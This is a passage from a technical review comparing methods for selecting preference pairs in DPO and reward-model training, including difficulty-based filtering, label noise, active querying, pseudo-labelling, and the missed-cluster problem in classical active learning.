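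On the Argilla dataset, a model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64 percent of the pairs, and one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81 percent. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed the smaller models' capacity. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from curves fitted to ten runs per model, but wrong labels alone seem unlikely to explain why the larger model did best with more of the hard pairs.

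The paper's example pairs suggest that the hard part of the dataset mixes demanding tasks with wrong labels. Around the sixtieth percentile of difficulty, the labels are right and the tasks are demanding, such as adding a fifteen-digit number or translating from Japanese into Filipino. At the top, two of the three examples have wrong labels. In one, the user asks for punctuation, but the response labeled as better adds a long essay about the Alaskan coast. The easiest pairs teach the model to reject a giggling, rambling style, but in one of the hardest, a gushing answer is labeled better than a plain "Yes." When the model confidently disagrees with such a label, it is probably right.

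Filtering by difficulty therefore removes label errors together with correct pairs that require skills the model lacks, and losing those correct pairs can hurt its performance in mathematics. On the school problems of GSM8K, the Mistral model scored 30.4 percent after DPO on all of UltraFeedback, 14.5 percent after DPO on the easier half, and 28.6 percent after DPO on the easiest 60 percent. The other three models scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower with the easier half than with all the pairs. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's fall partly to the missing mathematics pairs and partly to a conversational style that breaks the format the benchmark requires.

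Compared with training on all the data, selection nearly doubled Mistral's win rate on general instructions but halved its mathematics score. This is some of the clearest evidence in the literature that selection can harm performance in one area while improving the average. However, training a model on a random half of the data would show how much of the fall comes from the selection itself.

### Small margins under the model's own reward

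Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, favour hard pairs, which they describe as boundary cases with a small implicit reward margin. They argue that the DPO weight, 1 − p, is largest when the margin is zero. That is true only if no margin is negative, which they assume holds for well-aligned data. But they select the 10 percent of pairs with the lowest signed margins, starting with the most negative. If the scoring model disagrees with at least 10 percent of the labels, it gets every selected pair wrong.

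They also score the pairs with a different model from the one they train. For example, they use an aligned Llama 3 model to choose pairs for a smaller Gemma reward model, so the selected pairs are ones that Llama gets wrong, and Gemma may not share those errors. They report similar results when other models do the scoring, and suggest that the same pairs tend to be difficult for all models.

For all four datasets they tried, reward models trained on their selections scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons, than models trained on a random 10 percent, a sample of the same size. On the Skywork dataset, their selection gave 78 percent accuracy on difficult chat comparisons, against 64 percent with random selection. But its accuracy on reasoning was 61 percent, against 63 percent with random selection and 84 percent with all the data. Reasoning accuracy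 was lower than with random selection for three of the four datasets.

Response length explains part of the Skywork result, because the method of Qi and colleagues tends to select longer responses. Choosing the longest 10 percent of pairs gave a total score of 73.0, compared with 71.9 for random selection and 75.9 for their method.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the language model's own margin, m, with Δr, the difference between an outside reward model's scores for the two responses. Huang and colleagues first consider the signed score Δr − m, which is highest when Δr strongly favors the labeled response and m strongly favors the other. This score would rank the language model's confident errors at the top, but they reject it because the reward model may be wrong instead. In their example, the reward model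 scores an incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model's margin favors the correct one by 5.5, so the signed score is 11.7, nearly seven times the average.

The metric they recommend, alignment potential, uses absolute values:

|Δr| − |m|

The example now scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But it would also score 0.7 if the reward model were right and the language model wrong. The metric therefore avoids the language model's confident errors along with label errors, and favours pairs on which the reward model has a strong preference and the language model has almost none.

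To check the change, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the top 10 percent of pairs under each score. Its judgments matched the labels considerably more often for pairs chosen with absolute values. Label errors are therefore more common among strong disagreements between model and label, although some of those disagreements will be real mistakes by the model. On AlpacaEval 2, two models trained on the top 40 percent of pairs by alignment potential scored 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than when trained on a random 40 percent. The metric ranks confident errors low, so good results with it, including those in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, are not evidence that training on confident errors helps.

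### Small gaps under an outside reward

Other studies measure difficulty without using the trained model. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues try to isolate the effect of difficulty by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model that supplies the true scores. A pair is easy if its two scores are far apart and hard if they are close. Easy pairs consistently produced better results than hard ones in reward modelling, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning, especially with smaller models. Training on the easiest 20 percent of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, and easy pairs kept their advantage when the reward estimates were noisy.

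Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* by analysing how far the loss on a finite sample differs from its expected value. The data selection method in *Less is More* (2025) also favours large margins, to counteract the parameter shrinkage that noisy data causes.

One reason to prefer large gaps is that labels on close pairs are almost random. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, an annotator picks the response with the lower true score with probability σ(−Δr), which is 45 percent when the gap is 0.2 and 2 percent when it is 4. But the size of the gap does not show whether the model is right. A model can be confidently wrong about a pair that every annotator finds obvious, and Wibisono and colleagues would count that pair as easy.

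| Study | Pairs it treats as hard | Model that measures difficulty | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Negative margin | The model in training, rescored as it learns | Train on them |
| Gao and colleagues | Late learning, or high held-out loss | Copies of the model trained on other pairs | Drop the hardest |
| Qi and colleagues | Near-zero margin in theory, lowest signed margin in practice | A separate aligned model | Train on them |
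| Huang and colleagues | Near-zero margin with a large outside reward gap | The starting model and a reward model | Train on them |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Small outside reward gap | An oracle reward model | Prefer easy pairs |

Suppose a correctly labelled pair has an outside reward gap of 4 and a current margin of −4. SAGE ranks it near the top because the model is wrong. Wibisono and colleagues would also keep it, because they define a pair with a large gap as easy, so a preference for confident errors and a preference for easy pairs can both select the same pair. Huang and colleagues would probably leave it out, because its alignment potential is 4 − 4 = 0. Gao and colleagues would keep it if training on other pairs raises its margin to 2, where the loss is 0.13, and drop it if the margin stays at −4, where the loss is 4.0.

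### Do label errors explain the disagreement?

A natural explanation for the remaining conflict is that selecting confident errors helps when the labels are reliable, as in mathematics, and does harm elsewhere because of label errors. Suppose a model makes confident predictions on 10,000 pairs and is right on about 95 percent of them. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong at random, the model disagrees with about 590 labels and is wrong in 495 of those cases, or 84 percent. If 20 percent of the labels are wrong, it disagrees with about 2,300 and is wrong in only 400, or 17 percent, so the same selection rule would mostly train the model on wrong labels.

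As the model improves, label errors also make up a larger share of its disagreements with the labels. If 1 percent of labels are wrong and the model judges 99 percent of pairs correctly, half of the disagreements are label errors. Even a fairly clean dataset can therefore become a poor source of confident errors late in training, which is when SAGE filters most strictly.

Theory supports the first half of the explanation. Huang and colleagues prove that if the true rewards are known, always training on the pair with the largest gap between the model's margin and the true one takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. In their simulations it took about a sixth as many. Confident errors have some of the largest gaps, so seeking them out is clearly right in this setting. But the proof assumes that every response has its own adjustable parameter. In a language model, responses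 share parameters, so correcting one pair can make the model worse on others.

The hardest pairs in the Argilla dataset fit the second half of the explanation, and so does one result from Qi and colleagues. On SHP, a large dataset of human preferences, reward models trained on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest margins scored 62.8 on RewardBench, while those trained on a random 10 percent scored 68.8. Having less data may explain some of the difference, but label errors should also be most concentrated among the pairs with the most negative margins.

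Widening the selection to 10 percent raised the score to 70.6, slightly above the 70.1 for the full dataset. The pairs on which an aligned model most disagrees with the labels trained a better reward model than random pairs did. Label noise alone does not easily explain this, because Cleanlab flags nearly half of SHP as suspect and these pairs should be among the worst in the dataset.

Two other findings suggest that label errors are not the whole explanation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the range of useful pairs grew with model size, although the labels stayed the same. Easy pairs also kept their advantage over close ones with an oracle, which should not have happened if label errors were the only drawback of close pairs. However, the oracle result concerns outside reward gaps, so label errors may still explain the harm from pairs that the model gets confidently wrong.

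Comparing SAGE with Selective DPO cannot show whether label reliability is the explanation, because the experiments also differ in subject, loss function, measure of difficulty and share of the data kept. A direct test would swap the two responses in known proportions of the checked mathematics pairs and compare SAGE with random selection at each proportion. If the explanation is right, SAGE's advantage should shrink as the proportion of swapped pairs grows and eventually become a disadvantage.

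### Reducible holdout loss

Mindermann et al. (2022) proposed an early way to tell useful errors from bad labels when training classifiers. Their reducible holdout loss, which has the same form as LossDiff, is an example's loss under the model being trained minus its loss under a second model trained only on holdout data.

If a pair's label is wrong and does not follow a pattern, both models should have a high loss on it, and the difference is near zero. If the pair is a confident error that other data can correct, only the current model has a high loss. A pair the current model already gets right with confidence also has a difference near zero, because there is little loss left to remove.

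Gao and colleagues' held-out loss serves as the second term. Selective DPO drops pairs on which that loss is high, but it keeps pairs the model already gets right with confidence. SAGE uses only the current model's p, so it ranks mislabeled pairs alongside the model's real errors. Subtracting the held-out loss from the current model's loss addresses both problems. Zhang and colleagues' rule discards the pairs with the highest LossDiff, the ones Mindermann et al. would train on first.

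Zhang, Zhang and colleagues take a more flexible approach to reward modelling in *DORM*. They first weight pairs by the model's uncertainty and the disagreement between predictions, then adjust the weights to improve performance on a validation set. This adjustment partly tests whether doubtful pairs help, but only in the regions that the validation set covers.

The reducible loss indicates whether a model trained on other data can get the pair right, which is not quite the same as whether the label is correct. It has the same weakness as a target set. Systematic labelling mistakes in the holdout data make mislabelled pairs look like valuable corrections, and if both models get a correctly labelled pair wrong, the label looks wrong.

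The size of the holdout model matters for the same reason. Correct pairs that a 14-billion-parameter model can use but a 3-billion-parameter model cannot would appear irreducible when scored by the smaller model. In a similar experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs ordered by a 3-billion-parameter one. This ordering helped moderately, but less than the 7-billion-parameter model's own ordering.

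## Experiments in which the model chooses the pairs to be labelled

SAGE, Selective DPO and LossDiff all need labelled pairs. Without labels, a developer knows the size of a pair's margin but not its sign, and experimenters disagree about how to use the size. Some request labels for the pairs with the largest margins, some for those with the smallest, and others ignore the margin. In most of the experiments, a reward model or a larger language model provides the labels in place of human annotators.

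### Querying the largest margins

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) describe one of the earlier methods, which deliberately looks for confident errors. In each round, they draw a few thousand prompts at random and have the current model write two responses to each. They rank the pairs by absolute margin, |m|, and send the top 128 to GPT-4 to label. They then retrain the model with DPO from its original state on all the labels collected so far. They reason that when a label contradicts a confident prediction, the DPO weight is close to 1 and the pair produces a large update.

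This covers only one of the two possible labels. Suppose the model gives its preferred response a probability of 0.98, and annotators reject that response in a fraction e of such pairs. The average weight is then 0.98e + 0.02(1 − e), which exceeds the 0.5 of a toss-up only if e is above one half. The average squared weight exceeds that of a toss-up only if e is above about 26 percent. So if ∇m has the same length everywhere, querying large-margin pairs produces larger updates than querying toss-ups only while the model is wrong very often about pairs it is sure of.

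In the experiments, choosing pairs with large margins still beat choosing them at random. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters learned to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and a Pythia model of similar size learned to summarise Reddit posts. Over nine random seeds, the review model's win rate against its starting version was 82 percent after 256 labels, compared with 76 percent for random selection. After 768 labels, the rates were 90 and 88 percent. For summaries, the win rate against human-written ones was 60 percent after 512 labels, compared with 56 percent for random selection. As expected, the two methods did equally well after the first 128 labels, because the model is identical to its reference when those pairs are chosen and every margin is zero.

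Muldrew and colleagues also sorted the selected pairs by the probability the model had given to GPT-4's choice. Random selection produced a fairly even spread, while their large-margin rule selected many confident errors. The rule must also select confident successes, but this is still direct evidence that a developer can find confident errors before knowing any labels. The check pooled pairs from all prompts, so it doesn't show whether the rule selected pairs from any particular blind spot.

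### ActiveDPO, and why large margins lose their value

Lin and colleagues' *ActiveDPO* selects pairs whose gradients differ from those of pairs already labelled, and does not use the margin. In each round, the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 random prompts, which gives three pairs per prompt and a pool of 3,000. For every response, the developer computes the gradient of the implicit reward with respect to a small set of added parameters, compresses it to 8,192 numbers and scales it to unit length.

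A pair's score is the length of the difference between its two gradients, measured with V⁻¹ so that directions covered by earlier picks count for less. The developer takes the highest-scoring pair, adds it to V, and repeats until the batch holds 50 pairs. The annotator labels them, the model trains on the new labels for four epochs, and the next round begins with fresh responses from the updated model.

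The score comes from a bound on the model's error. For a very wide, fully connected network, and annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry assumption, the estimated margin differs from the true one by at most a constant times the score, plus a small remainder. If the constant were small and the bound held for language models, every confident error would have a high score. For example, a pair with an estimated margin of −4 and a true margin of 1 has an error of 5, which would require a high score. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that part of the proof is missing for transformers, the type of network used in language models. The bound also assumes that the network can represent the annotators' preferences, which may not be true in a blind spot.

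The ActiveDPO paper tested its method with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on TLDR and WebGPT. A public reward model labelled the pairs and also scored the trained model's responses to 100 prompts. ActiveDPO generally earned higher average rewards than random selection, APO and the large-margin method, though in one setting its lead had disappeared by the last round. However, if the reward model wrongly favours jargon, its labels train the model to use jargon, and the evaluation then records this as an improvement.

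The large-margin method did well with Gemma. With Llama-2 it had a good first round but then did worse than random selection. Lin and colleagues explain that early in training the model's reward estimates are poor, so many of its confident predictions are wrong and labels on them are useful. Later most of these predictions are right, and the labels only confirm them. Consistent with this, the calculated average weight of pairs at 0.98 falls from 0.50 to 0.12 when their error rate falls from 50 to 10 percent.

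But the explanation can't account for a lead in the first round, when every margin is zero. That lead must come from chance or from the method's other criterion, which favours prompts where the model's wording is hard to predict. The experiments also didn't include a count of how many of the selected pairs the model had wrong in each round, which would have tested the explanation directly.

In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma on two disjoint sets of examples and then trained both versions on each of three sets of preference pairs. The set that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. This supports choosing pairs with the model being trained rather than an outside model, and fits the earlier evidence that useful pairs differ between models.

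Letting the model write the responses has a drawback that no selection score can fix. If a model uses jargon in 95 percent of its answers to some kind of question, all three of its responses to such a question will contain jargon 86 percent of the time. In those cases, the annotator sees no plain alternative and can't express a preference for one. The error would therefore persist, though the cause is a gap in the pool rather than under-sampling.

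### Large margins against random selection

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, repeated the comparison with random selection on newer models. Their selector first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, where the model's wording is least predictable. It then picks the pairs of responses to these prompts with the largest absolute margins. They call the method uncertainty-based, although its second step favours pairs about which the model is certain.

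The experiments used four models of up to 7 billion parameters, each trained for 625 steps on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from one of three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) or one of three sizes of GPT-5. The same judge then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks served as a check on whether training had damaged the model's general abilities.

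The experiments showed no consistent gain in win rate over random selection. In the 27 reported combinations of task, judge and model, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table gives some of the results, averaged over three seeds. Win rates are in percent, and changes in benchmark accuracy are in percentage points.

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, large margin | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, large margin |
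|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3 | 64.3 | +0.56 | −0.58 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.11 | −9.42 |
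| UltraFeedback, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.63 | −9.40 |

With GPT-5 as judge on UltraFeedback, large-margin selection did not improve the model over its starting point. That would happen if most of the labels agreed with the model's existing preferences. Oh and colleagues did not report how often the labels disagreed with them, so this explanation is a guess.

The clearest benefit was for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where the model lost 10 to 12 points of benchmark accuracy under random selection and almost none under large-margin selection. The random results had standard deviations of 14 to 16 points over three runs, so the average losses come from one or two runs in which accuracy collapsed. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilize fragile models. But this protection is unreliable, since average accuracy still fell by more than 9 points in three combinations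 under large-margin selection, compared with six under random selection. In one of those three, Llama on UltraFeedback with the DeBERTa judge, random selection caused no loss.

Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. Human annotation can cost far more than a few minutes of computing, as Lin and colleagues argue in defence of their own method. But the extra time is wasted if labels for the selected pairs are no more useful than labels for randomly chosen pairs.

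The judges also made confident errors in these experiments. In one run with Beaver as judge, Gemma's answers shrank from about 206 characters until all 16 sampled answers were empty by step 500, yet the win rate was above 70 percent. Oh and colleagues deliberately included DeBERTa as a weak judge. The same reward model both labelled and scored the WebGPT experiments with ActiveDPO. Lin and colleagues measured rewards and win rates but not general ability, so some of their gains on WebGPT could reflect DeBERTa's mistakes.

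This negative result comes from only one selector, which favours large margins, so it provides little evidence about ActiveDPO's search for new gradient directions or about querying pairs that the model rates as nearly equal. Oh et al. name diversity-based methods as a next step and note that much larger models may behave differently.

### Preference variance

A developer can also choose which prompts to use before choosing any pairs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample several responses to a prompt, compute the probability p that one response beats the other for every pair, and take the variance of these probabilities. Each pair is counted in both orders, giving p and 1 − p, so the mean is always 0.5 and the variance is the average of (p − 0.5)². A pair with p = 0.5 contributes zero to this average, while a pair with p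 = 0.98 or 0.02 contributes 0.23. Preference variance is therefore another large-margin score, applied to prompts.

In practice, Guo and colleagues compute p with a separate reward model because the trained model's margins keep changing. The score then depends on how clearly the reward model distinguishes the responses, not on the trained model's confidence. A confident error can score high if the reward model strongly favours the other response. But if the trained model gives the same wrong answer five times, the five responses are nearly alike, the variance is close to zero, and the developer skips the prompt.

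They support the method with a theorem, by which the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the trained model's own preference variance. As stated, this would prevent DPO from ever starting. Before training, every p is 0.5 and the variance is zero, yet every labelled pair has a weight of 0.5. The bound can hold only if the labels are close to coin flips wherever the model's predictions are. If annotators prefer response A with probability q and the model gives it p, the average gradient over their labels is

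−(q − p) ∇m

where ∇m points towards A. At p = 0.5 this vanishes only if q is also 0.5. What matters for the average update is the gap between the model and the annotators, which the model's own variance can't reveal.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the highest-variance half of the prompts in two datasets. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates were 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than with a random half. The same reward model chose the prompts and labelled the pairs. In another test, they used the existing UltraFeedback labels, which they describe as human although GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Training on the top 10 percent of prompts gave a win rate of 34.3 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the full dataset. A random 10 percent would again be the fairer comparison.

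### DOTA: labelling a few pairs from each group first

A developer who can't recognise confident errors without labels can collect a few labels from each part of the pool and then decide where to collect more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who are not the group that developed LossDiff-IRM, described a method of this type called DOTA in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026). They aim to save computing, because generating and labelling responses to every prompt takes a lot of it even when a reward model does the labelling.

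DOTA begins with a random 3 percent of the prompts. The model writes responses, a reward model labels them, and the developer uses the resulting pairs to tune a text-embedding model, so that prompts likely to produce similar pairs end up close together. The developer then sorts all the prompts into clusters, 125 of them for HH-RLHF. In each round the model answers a few prompts from one cluster, the reward model labels the responses, and every labelled pair gets the score

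log π(y⁻|x) − log π(y⁺|x)

which is positive when the model is more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. The next round goes to the cluster with the highest average score plus a bonus for clusters that the developer has rarely sampled. When the selection reaches 30 percent of the pool, the model trains on it, and the process repeats for three iterations.

Zhang and colleagues present the score as an estimate of gradient length that takes little compute. They keep the reference model close to the trained one, so that the weight 1 − p stays near one half and the gradient is roughly β/2 times the gradient of the score. They infer that pairs with higher scores have longer gradients, but this doesn't follow, because the value of a function doesn't determine how steep it is. The score is a reasonable measure of how strongly the model's probabilities conflict with the labels,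 though it is sensitive to response length. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 50 give a score of 50, even though both are equally predictable per token.

For Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF, DOTA averaged 42.8 percent on nine benchmarks with fixed answers, compared with 39.3 for a random 30 percent of the prompts and 42.4 for all of them. It used less than a third of the computing needed to train on all the prompts. Taking equal numbers of prompts from every cluster gave 39.7, hardly better than random selection. Always choosing the cluster with the highest score, without the bonus, gave 40.9. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from concentrating on clusters where the model disagrees with the reward model while still sampling from the others.

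This is a promising way to find blind spots that fill whole clusters, but it could miss smaller ones. Suppose the average score is −20 in most of a cluster and +20 in a blind spot that makes up a tenth of it. The cluster then averages −16, and DOTA may never return to it. The bonus also fades quickly. With 125 clusters, a cluster that the developer has sampled once gets a bonus of about 17 after ten rounds and 0.3 after 1,250, so an unlucky first sample can keep DOTA from choosing that cluster again. And since the reward model supplies the labels, DOTA can find only errors that the reward model doesn't also make. Zhang and colleagues raise a related concern that, in their evaluation, a judge with the same biases as the reward model would make the results look better than they are.

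### Remaining uncertainty

Zhao and Jun take the opposite view from Muldrew and colleagues and spend labels only where the preferred response is still in doubt. Let m̂ be a pair's estimated margin, and let D be half the width of its confidence interval. The pair's remaining uncertainty is

D − |m̂|

which is how far the interval must shrink before it no longer contains zero. In each round, their greedy algorithm queries the pair with the highest value. A toss-up with D = 0.5 scores 0.5. A pair with an estimated margin of −4 and D = 1 scores −3, because its whole interval lies below zero, and it would need a D above 4.5 to overtake the toss-up.

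When the intervals are right, the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a design that reduces all intervals evenly. If there are d pairs with independent directions, and one pair has a small true margin ε while the others have a margin of 1, the even design needs d/ε² labels and the greedy rule needs d + 1/ε², up to constants and logarithms. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels.

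In an experiment on HH-RLHF, Zhao and Jun kept a Gemma 2 model fixed and trained only a linear reward function on its text representations. They hid the dataset's human labels and revealed them for each batch of 50 pairs that a method chose. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule gave better accuracy on held-out pairs than five other methods. D-optimal design did well at first but then stopped improving. Querying the pairs with the smallest estimated margins started slowly and caught up.

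Overall accuracy can hide a method's neglect of some pairs, but Zhao and Jun's synthetic experiment comes closer to testing for it. It used a more elaborate algorithm based on the same idea and a pool of 100 artificial pairs. Sixty pairs had large true margins and lay along separate directions, and 40 had small margins and shared one direction apart from the component that determined their margins. The method that queries the smallest estimated margins concentrated on the 40 close pairs. It left many of the other 60 with wide confidence intervals and did much worse than the other methods at establishing which response was preferred. This confidence-based rule left part of the pool under-studied, but the experiment did not make the model confidently wrong about those pairs. Zhao and Jun did not report how many labels each group received.

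None of these six studies deliberately creates a blind spot in the model and records how often the method selects pairs from it. An experimenter could do this by first training a model on data in which every label about jargon is reversed, until the model confidently prefers jargon where annotators would not. The experimenter would then run different selection methods on a fresh pool of pairs with correct but hidden labels, and measure under-sampling and entrenchment for the jargon pairs.

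### When the model labels its own confident pairs

A method that treats confident pairs as needing no human label can leave them out of training or let the model label them. If the model labels them, annotators label the uncertain pairs, and each confident pair gets a pseudo-label that marks the response the model ranks higher as the better one. In 2024, Ji, He and Gu proposed a method that uses both active queries and pseudo-labels. Muldrew and colleagues also mention work in which a model labels its own pairs, and suggest combining it with active querying.

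For a confident error, skipping and self-labelling have different effects. Let m and p refer, as before, to the ordering that annotators would record, even if the model labels the pair. Take one plain gradient step with learning rate η on this pair, and write a for η‖∇m‖². To first order, the new margin is

m + a(1 − p) with the correct label,
m if the developer skips the pair,
m − ap with the model's own label.

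The last line follows from swapping the two responses in the DPO loss. The model gives its own favourite a probability of 1 − p, so the weight is p, and the step points away from the correct response. With a = 1, the margins change as follows:

| Margin before the step | Correct label | Skipped | Model's own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3.02 | −4 | −4.02 |
| −2 | −1.12 | −2 | −2.12 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −1 | −1.27 |

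Self-labelling a pair the model gets wrong always makes the error more confident, whereas skipping the pair leaves the error as it is unless training on other pairs changes it. The harm is smallest when the model is already very confident. A hundred self-labelled steps take a margin of −4 only to about −5, but a margin of −1 to about −4.6. A developer who accepts pseudo-labels at moderate confidence can therefore turn mild errors into confident ones, which the method will no longer send to annotators. A very high confidence threshold avoids most of this harm, but it also removes most of the benefit, since a correct pseudo-label at m = 4 adds only 0.02 to the margin.

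Pseudo-labels can also cancel out correct labels from the same region. Suppose all the pairs in a blind spot have the same ∇m and the same p, that annotators correctly label a fraction f of them, and that the model labels the rest. The average change in the margin per pair is then

a[ f(1 − p) − (1 − f)p ] = a(f − p)

If annotators label 10 percent of the region, p rises from 0.02 to 0.10 and stops there, with the model still wrong about every pair. If the developer had skipped the other 90 percent, the average change would have been a·f(1 − p), which stays positive, and the same correct labels would eventually have reversed the error. With pseudo-labels, annotators would have to label more than half of the region to reverse the error, and a method that sends them only uncertain pairs may send none from this region.

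The developer could instead record the model's probability as a soft label, 0.98 for the response the model favours and 0.02 for the other. Then q equals p in the formula for the average gradient and the gradient is zero, so training on the pair has the same effect as skipping it.

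## How active learning has missed or mishandled regions in other tasks

In ordinary classification, an experimenter can hide the labels of a labeled dataset, let a method choose which ones to reveal, and then check what it missed. Most such work concerns uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the examples the model is least sure about. With preference pairs, uncertainty sampling would choose the pairs with the smallest absolute margins. Expected gradient length chooses the same pairs when every ∇m has the same length, so it can fail in the same ways.

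### Regions that never get a label

In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta constructs a small example in which uncertainty sampling permanently overlooks a region. The data lie on a line in four groups, which hold 45, 5, 5 and 45 percent of the points from left to right. The first group is all negative, the second and fourth are all positive, and the third is negative in its left half and positive in its right half. The model must pick a single threshold and label everything to the right of it positive.

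A small random starting sample may well come entirely from the two large groups. The first threshold then falls in the half-and-half group, and so does every later query, because the method always queries the points nearest the threshold. The threshold settles in the middle of that group. The model then confidently misclassifies the all-positive group, which is 5 percent of the data, because that group lies well away from the threshold. Moving the threshold to the left of both small groups would cut the error to 2.5 percent, but the method will not find that position however many more labels it collects.

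If the starting labels are chosen at random, the chance that none comes from the overlooked group is 60 percent with 10 labels and 8 percent with 50. A more flexible model would not solve the problem by itself. It could draw several boundaries and fit all four groups, but without a label from the overlooked group, it can fit its training data without the extra boundaries.

*Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach* (Kottke, Herde and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same behaviour on a two-dimensional toy dataset. After eight labels, uncertainty sampling had found one class boundary and kept querying around it. It would query the unlabelled area on the left only after it had queried every other candidate.

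The false confidence comes from how their classifier estimates a class probability. It uses the labels collected so far, weighting each by its similarity to the new example. Suppose an example lies far from all of them, and the weights add up to 0.001 for one class and 0.00001 for the other. The estimated probability is 0.99, the same as for an example with 99 close neighbours in one class and one in the other. If the developer adds one imaginary label to each class, the well-supported estimate drops only to 0.98, while the unsupported one drops to 0.50. A preference model's p has the same weakness, since it is a single number that doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

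On real data, this failure is called the missed cluster effect. *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006) studied active learning for sorting documents into categories. A follow-up, *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007), reports that about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters news collection were in missed clusters after 100 rounds.

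The follow-up covers 43 categories. In each, a linear classifier started with five relevant and five irrelevant documents and went through 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling. In a category coded GVIO, the classifier found 54 percent of the relevant test documents, compared with 77 percent when it trained on all the labels. In another category it found only 11 percent, although 84 percent of the documents it classified as relevant did belong to the category. A search of the unlabelled GVIO documents for terms unusually common among the labelled ones returned documents about 15 times as likely to be relevant as those in the whole pool. The classifier had wrongly rejected most of the relevant documents the search returned.

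But the comparison is with training on every label, so it doesn't show that random selection would have done better. Random selection often misses small clusters too. No category outside the three largest made up more than 4.3 percent of the collection, so 200 random labels would have included at most about nine relevant GVIO documents, whereas uncertainty sampling ended with 66.

Schütze and colleagues also concluded that, because active learning produces a biased training set, a developer can't easily tell from that set whether the model has learned a category. They gave evidence that no general and efficient method removes this bias. The same problem applies directly to preference data, where a developer who measures accuracy only on the pairs a method selected would learn little about the pairs it passed over.

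In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) compared active learning with random selection and tracked the model's confidence while it was missing a whole class. The task was to find names in text. They mixed news articles with biomedical texts so that words naming cancers were about nine times as common as words naming people, and the two never appeared in the same sentence. They first trained the model on 20 sentences that contained no names.

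For more than 4,000 labelled words, the model learned the cancer names but misclassified people's names with high margins. Eventually it labelled a few people's names as cancers with low confidence, the method queried them by accident, and the model then learned the class quickly. When the method selected whole sentences instead of single words, the delay grew to almost 30,000 words. Over ten runs with each type of starting set, selecting sentences this way did worse than random selection unless the starting set was full of people's names. Selecting single words did better than random selection with every starting set, but random selection is a very weak baseline there because so few words are names.

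Selecting whole sentences worked much better on ordinary biomedical text, where 26 percent of the sentences containing the common type of name also contained the rarer one. The method chose sentences because of the common names but also got labels for the rare ones, so the false confidence soon fell.

### Looking for confident mistakes on purpose

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, paid people to find what uncertainty sampling misses. They tested two classifiers meant to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Hate speech makes up less than 0.1 percent of web pages, so if a classifier misses 5 percent of it, an inspector would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one miss. Attenberg and colleagues instead asked online workers to submit offensive pages that the classifier considered harmless. The payment increased with the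 classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents per page.

For hate speech, the classifier misclassified 27 percent of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9 percent of a sample spread evenly over its confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were more than 25 percent and 16 percent, respectively. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100 percent confident that the page was harmless.

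These errors also followed patterns, as the idea of a blind spot requires. A new classifier trained on some of the workers' examples labeled the rest fairly accurately. It did poorly on the errors from the ordinary sample, so the workers had found a different kind of mistake.

The error rates don't show how common such mistakes are in normal use, because the workers could search the whole web and earned more by finding failures. Attenberg and colleagues also didn't test whether training on the errors would improve the original classifiers. They warn that oversampling a model's biggest mistakes "can be catastrophic for learning", as outliers can be in a linear regression. But they add that boosting, which gives extra weight to a model's errors, has been very successful.

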